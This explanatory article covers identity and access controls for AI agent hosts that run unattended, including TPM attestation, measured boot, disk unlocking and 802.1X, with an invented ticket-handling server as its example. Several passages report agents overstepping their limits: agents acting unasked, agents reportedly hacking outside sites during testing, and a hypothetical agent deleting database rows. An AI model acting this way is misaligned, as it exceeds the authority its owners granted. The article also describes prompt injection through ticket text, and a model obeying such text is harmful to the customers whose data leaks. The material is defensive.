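# Identity and Access Limits for AI Agent Hosts That Run Without a Human Session

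## What is an AI agent host that runs without a human session?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next step and software tools carry it out, for example by reading a file or running a command. An agent host is the machine on which that program runs and its tools act. It can be a physical computer or a virtual machine, which is a computer that exists only as software on a larger server. The model often runs elsewhere, in the data centre of a company that sells access to it. In that case, the host sends text to the model, gets the next step back and carries it out locally.

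A human session is the period in which a person is logged in to a machine or service and can answer a request to authenticate or approve. Web servers, nightly backups and payroll runs operated without human sessions long before AI agents. These programs follow fixed steps, so an administrator can list in advance which files a backup job will open. An agent chooses its steps based on the text it has just read, some of which strangers may have written. Nobody can list its actions in advance, so running it without a person present is riskier.

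A person who logs in provides several things that a host starting on its own must replace or do without. The person can pass a second factor, such as a code on a phone, which a thief with only the password lacks. Their password often unlocks other secrets, such as the key to an encrypted disk or a store of saved passwords. They can approve or refuse a program's request for more access. They are also looking at the screen, so they may notice problems that no rule covers.

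### The products that made the case common

Four products brought such hosts to a wide public in 2026. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the user's own machine as a background process and by default reads a checklist every 30 minutes to see whether anything needs doing, according to UN University's *The Lobster in the Machine*. That machine can be a home computer or a rented server. The software consultancy Thoughtworks, which restricts OpenClaw on its own managed systems, recommends a separate machine or account and a control port closed to the open internet, in Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*

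OpenAI launched its dots on 29 September 2026. Each dot works from its own cloud computer and, with permission, can also work directly on its owner's laptop (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). On 2 December, the company extended dots to its Plus plan worldwide and switched them on by default for Enterprise customers (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

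Meta's Muse, released in the United States on 8 September, runs on a dedicated virtual machine that Meta provides in the cloud. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that this machine holds both the agent and the person's data. Anthropic's Claude Duet followed on 21 October as a preview with a waiting list. It runs in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Duet*. "Always-on" is a loose term for these products. Duet checks its owner's accounts every few hours because nonstop checking would use up the plan's limits, according to Engadget's *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you*.

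The three cloud products don't need a person at the machine, but they ask the owner to approve some actions through an app. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, and Duet asks before payments and deletions. Dots need explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data, Business Standard reported. This is a human session with the app, but it provides limited oversight because the owner may be asleep when the request arrives. People also learn to tap through frequent requests, a problem Anthropic acknowledges in Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). One approval can also last a long time. Once an owner approves a saved login, a dot stays signed in to that website until the session expires or the owner clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

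OpenClaw has the opposite default: on an installation with a single trusted operator, the agent runs commands on the host without approval prompts. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defends this as intentional. Yet the standard installation still depends on a login. On Linux it installs as a user service, a background program that belongs to one person's account, although OpenClaw recommends a system service for shared or always-on servers. The vendor guide *How to Install OpenClaw on Linux with Systemd and Auto-Start* warns that if an owner starts the default version over a remote connection and then closes the terminal, the agent stops. A Linux setting called lingering fixes this by starting the account's services at boot, before anyone logs in.

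Companies can also run agents on infrastructure they control. When OpenAI announced its acquisition of Ona, it described agents that run inside a customer's cloud environment while OpenAI supplies the model and the coordination. The customer then has to decide where the agents run, what they can reach and what their credentials allow.

### The ticket host

The ticket host, an invented example of a company machine of this kind, is a small dedicated server whose agent handles software problems that customers report. The agent connects to four destinations, and in the crudest set-up it keeps one long-lived secret for each in a single configuration file on the server's disk.

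| Destination | What the agent does there | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Support system | Reads tickets | Access token |
| One database | Looks up records that bear on a ticket | Account name and password |
| One code repository | Opens pull requests (proposed code changes for others to review) | Access token |
| One model provider | Sends text and receives the model's next step | Provider's key |

The server also needs its own credential to join the company's network, and a route to the servers that supply its patches. The agent runs 20 times a day for 6 minutes each, or two hours in total, but the secrets in the file stay valid for all 24. The machine restarts at 03:00, after patches. Nobody is there to type a disk password or read a code off a phone, so the machine has to reconnect to its four destinations without help.

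### Basic security terms

Authentication establishes who or what is connecting, and authorisation decides what that party may do. When the ticket host contacts the database, the database checks the password and then whether the account may read the requested table. A host can authenticate correctly and still have far too much permission.

Passwords have an obvious weakness, since the host must hand the secret over in order to use it. Key pairs avoid this. The host keeps a private key to itself and gives out a matching public key. To authenticate, it goes through a short exchange:

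1. The server sends a fresh random number.
2. The host uses its private key to compute a signature on that number.
3. The server checks the signature with the public key.

The private key never crosses the network, and a recording of the exchange can't be reused later because the next random number will be different. The method is secure only if nobody can compute the private key from the public key.

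The server still has to identify the public key's owner, which it does with a certificate. This is a short document that ties the key to a name and an expiry date and is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation the server trusts. Certificates are not secret, and a stolen one is useless without the private key.

An access token is a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of permission, usually for a limited time. Most tokens work for anyone who presents them. A thief who copies the ticket host's repository token can use it from any computer until it expires or someone cancels it.

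Least privilege is the rule that each account gets only the permissions its job requires. The agent on the ticket host should be able to read tickets and open pull requests, but not delete tickets or merge pull requests into the product.

Zero trust is the principle that network location is not a reason to trust a request, so requests from inside the company's network must be verified just as those from outside are. OpenClaw's process for admitting a new device, called pairing, is an example. By default, the gateway (OpenClaw's central process) connects back to the device over SSH, an encrypted remote-login protocol, and reads the device's key. It approves the device only if that key exactly matches the one in the pending request. A private network address makes the device eligible for this check but is not enough for approval. OpenClaw also has a setting, off by default, that trusts devices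 by location, approving first-time devices from listed address ranges.

### Four kinds of identity

People often use "the agent's identity" for four different things. A credential that settles one of them may leave the other three open.

| Term | Definition | What it proves | What it fails to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine identity | A credential that proves which machine is connecting, whoever uses it | This is the ticket host | Which program on the ticket host sent the request |
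| Workload identity | A credential that proves which running program is connecting | This is the agent program, not some other process | Whether anyone permitted the action, or whether hostile text has misled the model |
| Agent identity | The named account or identifier under which an agent's actions are authorised and logged | Which agent the log should name for an action | That any person wanted the action |
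| Delegated authority | Permission that a person or organisation has granted to an agent to act on its behalf | Someone entitled to grant the permission did so | That this particular action is what they had in mind |

Muse clearly illustrates the difference between a machine and the workloads running on it. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Muse's virtual machine contains two separate security zones. The agent and its tools run in an isolated cell, and security-sensitive services run outside it. A credential that identified only the machine would be the same in both zones, so a compromised agent could pass for the services that are supposed to restrain it.

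An agent's identity is most often lost when the agent uses a person's account. Digital Trends' *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without handing over the keys* points out that after 1Password fills in a login for Claude, the agent can act in the account as an authenticated user. A website that records only the account name will then attribute the agent's actions to the account's owner. Riley reported that OpenAI has previewed an alternative for employers, in which specialist agents have their own identity and credentials for a single defined job, such as invoice processing. An auditor can then distinguish the agent's actions from those of the staff.

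Delegated authority can spread to people who never received it. OpenClaw warns that everyone who can message an OpenClaw agent that has tools shares the authority delegated to that agent. A colleague with no database account could ask the agent to run a query. On the ticket host, even more people share the agent's authority, because any customer can put text in front of it by filing a ticket.

### The threats

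Stolen credentials are the most familiar danger. According to UN University, researchers disclosed a flaw in OpenClaw in January 2026, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that let any website steal authentication tokens and run code on the victim's machine through one malicious link. Anthropic has also observed misuse of stolen enterprise credentials. Such misuse is hard to detect because each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary by itself, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains, and only a pattern over time reveals the theft.

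Vendors have responded by keeping secrets out of the agent's reach. Help Net Security reported that in Duet, a separate service outside the agent's workspace adds the sign-in token to each request to a connected app. Because the agent never holds the token, it cannot leak it, but it can still misuse the access the token provides.

That makes prompt injection possible, in which hostile text redirects the agent. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A ticket might describe a plausible bug and then include an instruction to paste customer records into the agent's next pull request. Thoughtworks uses a test from the programmer Simon Willison, who coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and external communication in one agent. It considers a leak likely when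 all three are present. The ticket host clearly has the first two. Its ways of sending data out are more limited than an email account, but anyone who can read the repository can read a pull request.

Neither Meta nor OpenClaw relies on the model to resist manipulation. Meta designed Muse on the assumption that the agent may be under attack, and offers up to $130,000 for a successful injection that affects one user, according to Sheasha. OpenClaw advises owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to assume that the model can be manipulated. Consistent with this advice, the project closes vulnerability reports that show only prompt injection, without bypassing a policy, login or sandbox (an enclosure that confines a program). Under those rules, it is not a security bug when an agent with broad permissions obeys a hostile message, so the owner is responsible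 for the damage.

Agents also go wrong with no attacker involved. UN University collected stories of OpenClaw agents acting unasked, in which one user's agent set up a dating profile and another's filed a legal rebuttal to an insurance refusal. These are anecdotes about lightly supervised hobby machines, but Business Standard reported a more serious case in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Australian government health website during internal testing. On the ticket host, an agent might conclude that some old database rows are causing a bug and try to delete them, and its database account's permissions would determine whether it succeeds.

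The remaining threat is a poisoned update. An update channel is the path by which new software, settings, add-ons or instructions reach the host and take effect. On the ticket host, patches arrive overnight and usually install with high privileges. Agents can receive harmful updates in more forms, because plain text can change their behaviour as much as code can. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, centre on a file of written instructions, and an agent can search a public registry of more than 13,700 skills and fetch the ones it needs. UN University noted that Cisco's security researchers had demonstrated a third-party skill that sent data out without the user's awareness. An attacker who gets into the update channel doesn't need to steal a key, because the altered program runs on the right machine, under the right account, and can read every secret in the configuration file.

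## How can a machine prove its identity when nobody is present?

The ticket host keeps its secrets in a file that anyone who copies it can use. Encrypting the file doesn't solve this, because the agent program would need a decryption key after the 03:00 restart, and a key on the same disk is as easy to copy as the file. A vault, a separate server that provides secrets to authenticated clients, is tidier, but the host needs another secret to authenticate to it. Engineers call this the bootstrapping problem. Normally a person supplies the first secret from memory, but nobody is present when this host restarts.

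Companies that enrol fleets of devices have the same difficulty. Smallstep's *ACME Device Attestation Explained* says many still use SCEP, a protocol more than 20 years old in which a device uses a secret password to get a certificate. Anyone who learns a reusable password could enrol their own machine. API keys, the fixed strings that services such as the model provider issue to customers, are no better as a first secret. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the internet's standards body, the IETF, calls them an antipattern for agent identity, partly because they are hard to replace.

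The usual solution is a private key that the machine can use but cannot read.

### Keys that stay in a chip

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security processor, either a separate chip or a protected part of the main processor. It generates key pairs and signs data, and it can do so without ever releasing the private keys. Any signature from such a key must therefore come from that particular TPM, as Microsoft's *Key Attestation* points out. A thief who copies the ticket host's whole disk gets no usable key. The owner can let the key work without a password, so the host can sign at 03:00 with nobody there.

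A signature shows only that some chip holds some key. The company also needs to know which machine the chip is in. IEEE's *802.1AR* (2018), a standard for device identity, addresses this for equipment that runs unattended and has no user to authenticate. The maker installs an initial device identifier (IDevID), and the owner's network administrator can add a locally significant device identifier (LDevID).

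The identity a maker gives a device lasts for the life of the product. The TPM generates a key in the factory, and the maker certifies it along with details such as the serial number, according to *IDevID and IAK*, part of the manual for the open-source attestation tool Keylime. Pfaff et al. note in *Secure Device Identity Profile* that this certificate, unlike the owner's, cannot contain network names or addresses.

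The owner's identity can also protect against theft at the factory. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, gives the example of Caliptra, a design for a chip's security block. Caliptra derives the local key from the factory secret and extra random data, which the owner may program into the chip when it arrives. A thief who extracted the factory secret in the supply chain couldn't compute the local key without that data.

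### Enrolment and renewal

Enrolment of the ticket host could go like this:

1. The company notes the new server's serial number and loads the maker's public certificate into its own enrolment server.
2. On first start, the ticket host's TPM generates an attestation key, which signs only statements that the TPM itself produces.
3. The host sends the public half of this key to the enrolment server, along with its factory certificates.
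4. The enrolment server checks the maker's signature and looks up the serial number.
5. The enrolment server sends a challenge to test whether the attestation key really sits in the TPM.
6. The attestation key signs a description of another key in the same TPM, which the host will use for network connections.
7. The company's certificate authority issues a local certificate that ties the network key to the name "ticket-host".

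The challenge relies on decryption because every TPM has an endorsement key that identifies the chip but can generally only decrypt, according to the tutorial *Endorsement Keys are (Generally) Decrypt-Only*. The enrolment server picks a small random secret and encrypts it with the public endorsement key, together with the name of the attestation key, as set out in *TPM2_MakeCredential()*. The TPM decrypts the message and checks that it holds a key with that name before releasing the secret, which the host sends back. If an impostor generated the attestation key in ordinary software, where copying is easy, the challenge would fail even on a machine with a genuine TPM, because the TPM would find no matching key. Google's *Credential Activation* describes the result as remote proof that both keys are on the same TPM. In Keylime, the factory's attestation key also signs the new one, tying the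 new key to the machine's factory identity.

Separate attestation keys also protect privacy. A device can use a different key with each organisation that checks it, so a bank can recognise a returning device without learning its underlying identity (tpm2-software, 2020). A company checking its own server doesn't need this protection.

Some set-up details can weaken or break the scheme. By default, Keylime's registration server also accepts machines that present only an endorsement key, so an owner who wants to require the factory identity must change an option. The certificate must also be available while nobody is logged in, so Palo Alto Networks' *Pre-Logon Prerequisites* tells administrators to put it in the Local Machine store on Windows or the System keychain on a Mac.

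Once enrolled, the ticket host can authenticate to the vault and fetch its other secrets each time it starts. It keeps them only in memory, so the configuration file no longer needs to contain them. Kasselman and colleagues describe a similar exchange for older services that don't support certificates, in which the agent uses its main credential to obtain one that the service accepts.

The local certificate expires, so the host must renew it without human help. For example, if the certificate lasts 24 hours, a system service could request a new one every 8 hours, whether or not the agent is running. The host signs each request with its current key, and the certificate authority can require fresh evidence about the machine before renewing. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short lifetimes partly because the authority can stop renewing credentials instead of cancelling them one by one.

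Short lifetimes make outages more dangerous. With these numbers, the host has at least 16 hours left when a renewal fails. If the certificate authority breaks on Friday evening and stays down until Monday, the certificate expires and the host loses access. The host then has to enrol again using its factory identity, which works only if the company still allows it. A week-long certificate would survive the weekend, but a machine the company no longer trusts could keep its access for up to a week. This adds less risk than a week-long token would, because a thief can't copy the key.

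### Apple devices and cloud machines

Macs with Apple's own processors have a Secure Enclave, a protected processor that does a similar job. The operating system stores a wrapped secret, which only the Secure Enclave that created it can turn back into the private key, using other data unique to that chip. Erasing the device destroys part of that data, so a backup can't recover the key, even on the same Mac. According to Apple, a Mac that used the key to identify itself to its management service drops out of management after a restore, but it fetches its profile and enrols again if the company had enrolled it automatically.

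Apple also vouches for the device. In Managed Device Attestation, a server run by the company that manages the Mac sends a fresh, unpredictable code, and the Mac requests an attestation from Apple's servers. They return a certificate containing the code and details such as the serial number, the operating system version and whether secure boot is on. The company's certificate server checks all this before issuing its own certificate, which the Mac can present to others, such as web and VPN servers. When Apple introduced the system, it acknowledged that the company has to trust the Secure Enclave and Apple's attestation servers, which consult Apple's manufacturing records.

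A rented virtual machine has no chip of its own, so the cloud provider vouches for it. A program on the machine requests a signed statement of its identity from a special local address. Amazon's version lists the machine's ID, account and region. Google's is a token that expires after an hour and names the intended recipient, because a stolen statement could otherwise be used elsewhere. Several providers also offer virtual TPMs, which imitate the chip, but the owner still has to trust the provider that operates them.

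| | TPM in a physical server | Apple's Secure Enclave | Cloud instance identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the machine | The makers of the chip and server | Apple | The cloud provider |
| What the evidence covers | Where the keys are and, if the owner collects it, which software started | Serial number, system version and security settings | Machine ID, account and location |
| What the private key signs | The host's own connections | The host's own connections | The provider's statement about the host |
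| Main difficulty without a person | The owner must keep enrolment and checking servers running | Erasing or restoring the device destroys the key | Other programs on the machine can often request the same statement |

For the ticket host, a physical server that the company owns, the TPM is the natural choice.

### Measured boot and remote attestation

A genuine machine can run altered software. Measured boot uses a hash function to record which software started. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same number.

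*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the IETF's description of how such checks fit together, gives an example with three layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. The bootloader measures the kernel, the operating system's core, before starting it, and the kernel can then measure an application in the same way. On the ticket host, that application would be the agent program.

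The measurements go into a register in the TPM. No program can write a chosen value there. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM combines the old value with the new measurement:

new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement)

A toy version shows the effect, using simple arithmetic instead of a real hash. Each step multiplies the register's old value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 0. In the right-hand column, an attacker has altered the kernel, which changes its measurement from 45 to 46.

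| Software measured | Normal start | Altered kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Bootloader (12) | 0 × 31 + 12 = 12, remainder **12** | 0 × 31 + 12 = 12, remainder **12** |
| Kernel (45 or 46) | 12 × 31 + 45 = 417, remainder **29** | 12 × 31 + 46 = 418, remainder **30** |
| Agent program (7) | 29 × 31 + 7 = 906, remainder **33** | 30 × 31 + 7 = 937, remainder **64** |

The final value is 64 instead of 33, although the agent program is the same in both cases. The order matters too, since measuring the kernel before the bootloader would give 71.

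The altered kernel can't erase its own measurement, because the bootloader recorded it before the kernel ran. But it could report a false measurement for the agent program. In the toy version, reporting 73 instead of 7 brings the register back to 33, since 30 × 31 + 73 = 1,003, which leaves a remainder of 33. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, finding such a value is infeasible.

The register is useful only if another computer checks it. Birkholz and colleagues call the machine being checked the attester, the system that evaluates its evidence the verifier, and the system that acts on the result the relying party. On the company's network, these could be the ticket host, a checking server and the certificate authority. The checking server sends a fresh random number, as in any key-pair login, and the TPM signs that number together with the register's value. The checking server then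 verifies the signature and compares the value with those of known good software.

The host's evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the host sends its evidence directly to the verifier and receives a signed result, which it can show to several relying parties. In the background-check model, the host sends its evidence to a relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model avoids repeated checks, but the result can become outdated, since one issued at 03:00 doesn't show the machine's state at noon.

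An unreachable verifier can also block a healthy host. The company should decide beforehand whether the ticket host then keeps reduced access or loses all access. The company faces the same choice when the measurements don't match, which can happen after a legitimate patch as well as an attack.

The company must also decide which machines to trust. A verifier can accept every device that a manufacturer endorses, or only devices whose keys the owner has listed. Birkholz and colleagues note that restricting trust to listed keys is often important, because someone who physically has a device can attack it in more ways. A company with a single ticket host can easily list its key, but relying on the manufacturer's endorsement scales better to thousands of machines.

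Attestation can also replace a manual restart, which normally requires someone to press the power button. Some malware blocks restarts so that updates can't take effect. Birkholz and colleagues describe a timer in protected hardware that restarts the machine unless the timer regularly receives fresh attestation results.

### What a valid proof leaves open

An attacker who controls the running ticket host can use its TPM to sign whatever the vault or the network requires without copying the key, and the resulting connection looks genuine. This is still better than a stolen token, because the attacker can't create new signatures after losing access to the host.

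Short-lived certificates don't remove such an attacker either. Breaking into a program after it has started doesn't change the boot measurements, so the host passes its next check and gets a new certificate. The 03:00 restart would remove an attacker whose code is only in memory, but not necessarily one who had changed a file that measured boot doesn't cover, such as the agent's written instructions.

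Apple's list of threats that its attestation addresses is similarly limited. It covers devices that misreport their properties, send outdated evidence or present another device's identifiers, as well as stolen keys and hijacked certificate requests. It does not include a genuine, up-to-date device that does something harmful.

Agents widen the gap between what a host measures at startup and how it later behaves. A prompt injection in a ticket can change what the agent does without changing anything the host measured. The provider can also change the agent's behaviour by replacing the model, without touching the host. In both cases, the checking server receives the same correct value as before. Even identifying the connecting program requires further evidence, such as the program-level credentials of the SPIFFE framework.

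### Replacing the algorithms

A key stored in a TPM is still only as secure as the cryptographic algorithm it is used with. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards specify replacement algorithms designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers.

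Three days earlier, US security agencies had confirmed that the companies' discoveries affected some systems in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST didn't name any algorithms in its statement either. The public therefore can't tell whether the findings concern the algorithms in a particular TPM, and none of these announcements shows that machine certificates are broken.

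Some coverage confused these findings with separate research that Anthropic had published on 30 November, which weakens the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic said that the research posed no practical break, but that it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Owners should still move to the new standards but expect to change algorithms again.

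An ordinary update can add new algorithms to the ticket host's software, and the certificate authority can issue a different local certificate at the next renewal, but the TPM can generate only the kinds of key it supports. Keylime's standard templates for factory identities list only RSA and elliptic-curve keys, which post-quantum algorithms are meant to replace. STMicroelectronics' *ST33KTPM-IDevID provisioning profile ST1 description* covers a TPM that arrives with two elliptic-curve key pairs and their certificates already installed. The owner can't turn these into post-quantum identities, because their value comes from the maker's signature.

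The code that checks the machine's firmware, its lowest layer of software, can be even harder to change. If that code and its public key are stored in read-only memory, they cannot be updated. According to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that such algorithms "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime" and that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to costly hardware replacement.

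In March 2026, the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, added post-quantum algorithms to its TPM standards, with ML-KEM for endorsement keys and ML-DSA for attestation keys (Trusted Computing Group, *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks*, 2026). A "TPM 2.0" label doesn't guarantee support for either, since many older chips carry the same label. Buyers should look for conformance to version 1.07 of the group's PC Client profile, which sets the minimum requirements (Trusted Computing Group, *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?*).

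Companies have a further reason to replace the identities of unattended machines early, while the old keys are still sound. A company would normally use a host's old identity to enrol its new one remotely. If attackers could already forge the old identity, they could enrol a machine of their own, so the company would have to send someone to the server.

The NSA warned in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. This makes it urgent to upgrade the encryption on network traffic. The ticket host's database traffic might contain customer records that will still be sensitive in ten years, whereas a forged machine identity is useful only while some service still accepts it. The company can often upgrade the encryption in software now, without waiting for a new TPM, if the services at the other end support it.

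The official deadlines mostly concern governments. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and federal agencies have until 2030 to finish switching, Otto reported. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a "measured approach" for most users. For the ticket host's owner, that means listing the algorithms in each component and requiring post-quantum support in the next server purchase. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA also advises operators of those systems to buy equipment with enough memory and processing power for later algorithms, and to isolate and monitor any systems they can't fix immediately.

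## What can the host reach before anyone logs in?

The ticket host can use its machine certificate only once enough of the system has started. The nightly restart at 03:00 goes through six stages:

1. The firmware starts the bootloader, and the TPM records the boot measurements.
2. The host unlocks its encrypted disk.
3. The operating system starts its background services.
4. The office's network switch admits the host.
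5. The host opens an encrypted tunnel to the company's main network.
6. The agent program starts, identifies itself and begins its first task.

Suppose the server is in a branch office and has to get past both the switch and the tunnel's gateway. Most startup stages depend on an earlier one. For example, the tunnel needs a certificate stored on the disk, so the disk must be readable first. If the owner accidentally makes two stages wait for each other, the host never finishes restarting.

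### Unlocking the disk

Disk encryption protects a machine that is switched off, but at every start the key has to come from somewhere.

BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, offers four ways to unlock a disk on a machine with a TPM, according to Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures*. By default, the TPM releases the key by itself. BitLocker can also require a PIN, a USB stick holding part of the key, or both. A PIN rules out an unattended restart. A USB stick left in the machine would work, but a thief would take it along with the server, so the TPM-only default suits an unattended host best. If someone has changed the firmware settings or critical startup files, BitLocker stops and requires a recovery password.

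Like remote attestation, this check can fail after a legitimate patch. Arch Linux's *systemd-cryptenroll* describes a Linux tool that gives the owner two options. The owner can tie the disk key to the exact measurements of the current software, but then an update to that software locks the disk. Or the owner can tie the disk key to a signing key, and the TPM then releases the disk key for any set of measurements with a valid signature. For the ticket host, someone would sign the measurements of each new kernel before the 03:00 restart. However, an old kernel with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so a thief could start that one instead.

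By default, the tool doesn't tie the disk key to any measurements. Unless the owner chooses some or supplies a policy, anyone who starts the server from their own USB stick could get the key from the TPM. Red Hat's *Configuring automated unlocking of encrypted volumes by using policy-based decryption* also recommends adding a strong passphrase, so that a person can still open the disk if the measurements change unexpectedly.

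A second approach unlocks the disk only on the company's premises. Microsoft's *Network Unlock* describes a Windows feature that does this. Before Windows starts, the boot manager gets a network address and broadcasts an encrypted key. A server in the office decrypts that key and sends it back encrypted with a temporary key. The boot manager combines it with a second key that only the TPM can decrypt, and the result unlocks the disk. If no server answers, BitLocker normally prompts for a PIN. The feature needs a wired connection, suitable firmware and a Windows domain (a group of machines under central management). It also relies on 2048-bit RSA, so its owner will eventually have to replace it.

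On Linux, Clevis does a similar job with a server called Tang. During set-up, Clevis uses Tang's public key to generate an encryption key for the disk, then discards that key. At each start, it recovers the key by contacting the Tang server. Red Hat notes that Tang never handles the client's keys, so a break-in at the server doesn't directly expose its clients' disks. But Tang doesn't authenticate its clients. Any computer that can reach the server can use it, so a stolen disk could be unlocked in another computer on the same network.

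Clevis can therefore require Tang and the TPM together. It uses Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into parts so that a chosen number of them are needed to rebuild it. With a threshold of two, the secret is the height at which a straight line starts. If the line starts at 5 and rises by 3 per step, the two parts are its heights after one step and two steps, 8 and 11. The difference between them is the rise per step, 3, and subtracting that from 8 gives the secret, 5. The 8 alone isn't enough, because a line from any starting height could pass through it. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic. Clevis encrypts one part with the TPM and the other with Tang, so a thief needs both the original machine and a connection to the office network.

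With only one Tang server, the ticket host couldn't restart while that server was down. Clevis can nest one threshold inside another, so the owner could require the TPM plus either of two Tang servers. Both servers should stay in the branch office. If they were at headquarters, the host would have to reach them through its tunnel, which it can't open until its disk is unlocked.

Macs are much harder to restart unattended. FileVault, Apple's disk encryption, requires a user's credentials during startup. On Macs with Apple's own processors running macOS 26 or later, someone can unlock the disk remotely over SSH, according to Apple's *Intro to FileVault*. This SSH login accepts only a password, because the SSH settings are on the locked part of the disk (Apple manual, quoted in Tsai, 2025).

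Unlocking FileVault after a restart is still a manual step. greenmini.host's *FileVault on your hosted Mac Servers* warns customers that after an unexpected restart their server stays down until they notice. In *Automated FileVault unlock via external secret provider in headless server deployment*, on Apple's developer forum, a company running Mac minis as servers asked for something like Network Unlock. The suggested workaround was to automate the SSH login, which would require a second computer to store the Mac's password. The simplest advice in heise's *Remote Desktop* is to turn FileVault off on headless machines (those without a screen and keyboard). The internal disk stays encrypted, but the Mac then unlocks it for anyone who presses the power button.

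| Unlocking method | What the 03:00 restart needs | If a thief carries the whole machine away |
|---|---|---|
| BitLocker with TPM only | Boot software that passes the TPM's check | The disk unlocks |
| BitLocker with Network Unlock | TPM and a server in the office | BitLocker asks for a PIN |
| Linux with TPM and signed measurements | Boot software with a valid signature | The disk unlocks |
| Linux with TPM and Tang | TPM and a Tang server in the office | The disk stays locked |
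| FileVault on | Someone, or another computer, to send a password | The disk stays locked |
| FileVault off | Nothing | The disk unlocks |

For the ticket host, Linux with a TPM and two local Tang servers is the best fit.

### Programs and secrets available before login

Some programs can't run before anyone logs in, even if the disk is unlocked. All three major operating systems separate programs that belong to the machine from programs that belong to a person's session.

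| System | Starts without a login | Normally waits for a login | Secrets a machine-level program can use | Secrets tied to a person's login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Services | Programs in a user's startup list | The Local Machine certificate store and protected files | Data encrypted under that person's password |
| macOS | Launch daemons | Launch agents | The System keychain and protected files | The data protection keychain |
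| Linux | System services, and user services with lingering | Ordinary user services | Files that the service's account can read | The desktop's password store |

Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support, explains that on a Mac a launch daemon runs all the time, while a launch agent has one instance for each logged-in user, so no launch agents run when nobody is logged in. OpenClaw's *Gateway lifecycle on macOS* describes a standard installation that uses a launch agent. OpenClaw therefore stays off after a restart until someone logs in.

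Turning the agent into a daemon solves that problem but may break its access to secrets. The data protection keychain, the newer of the Mac's two kinds of password store, works only in a user's login session, and Apple's *TN3137* specifically rules out daemons. Developers often store secrets in files instead. it-huset's *Phase 6 — Deployment*, a community guide to OpenClaw, moves secrets from the agent's main configuration file to the daemon's settings on a Mac, or to a separate secrets file on Linux. File permissions keep other accounts out, but the agent's account can still read all the secrets. The ticket host doesn't need such a file because it uses the vault.

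With automatic login, the machine logs in to a chosen account at startup, so launch agents run and the keychain opens. The it-huset guide requires this for one of its Mac set-ups, which runs OpenClaw in a virtual machine.

Automatic login is a weak workaround because the machine has to store the account's password, or something equivalent, where an intruder with administrator rights can recover it. It also unlocks everything tied to that account, including secrets the agent doesn't need. Anyone who plugs in a keyboard can use the open session, and the logs record the login as if the account's owner had been there.

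On a Mac, automatic login also conflicts with FileVault. In *Automatic Login disabled because FileVault is on* (deh2k, 2025), the owner of a headless Mac mini reports that macOS had disabled automatic login for this reason and that they couldn't turn FileVault off. A reply blamed a bug in macOS 26 and suggested a terminal command. Even when the command works, the owner gives up disk protection for a login session that the agent shouldn't need. On Linux, a dedicated account and a system service would do the same job without a login session or the loss of disk protection.

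### Joining the office network

The next barrier is the network socket in the wall. Many companies control it with 802.1X, a standard under which a switch blocks ordinary traffic from a newly connected device until the device authenticates. EAP-TLS is the version that uses certificates. It borrows the handshake of mutual TLS, in which both ends prove their identity:

1. The ticket host connects, and the switch lets through only authentication messages.
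2. The switch relays those messages to an authentication server, which sends its certificate.
3. The host checks that certificate, so it doesn't join an impostor's network.
4. The host sends its own certificate and a signature from the key in its TPM.
5. The authentication server checks both and tells the switch to open the port, often onto a particular segment of the network.

None of this needs a person, but it can conflict with unlocking the disk over the network. The host must reach Tang before it can read its disk, and the disk normally holds the certificate that the host must present to the switch. Apple says FileVault's remote unlocking works over Ethernet only if the connection is open or unauthenticated. The switch can avoid the conflict by placing unauthenticated devices on a small segment that contains only the Tang servers. Alternatively, the owner can keep a copy of the certificate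 on the unencrypted part of the disk and add 802.1X software to the early boot system. The copy is safe there because the private key stays in the TPM.

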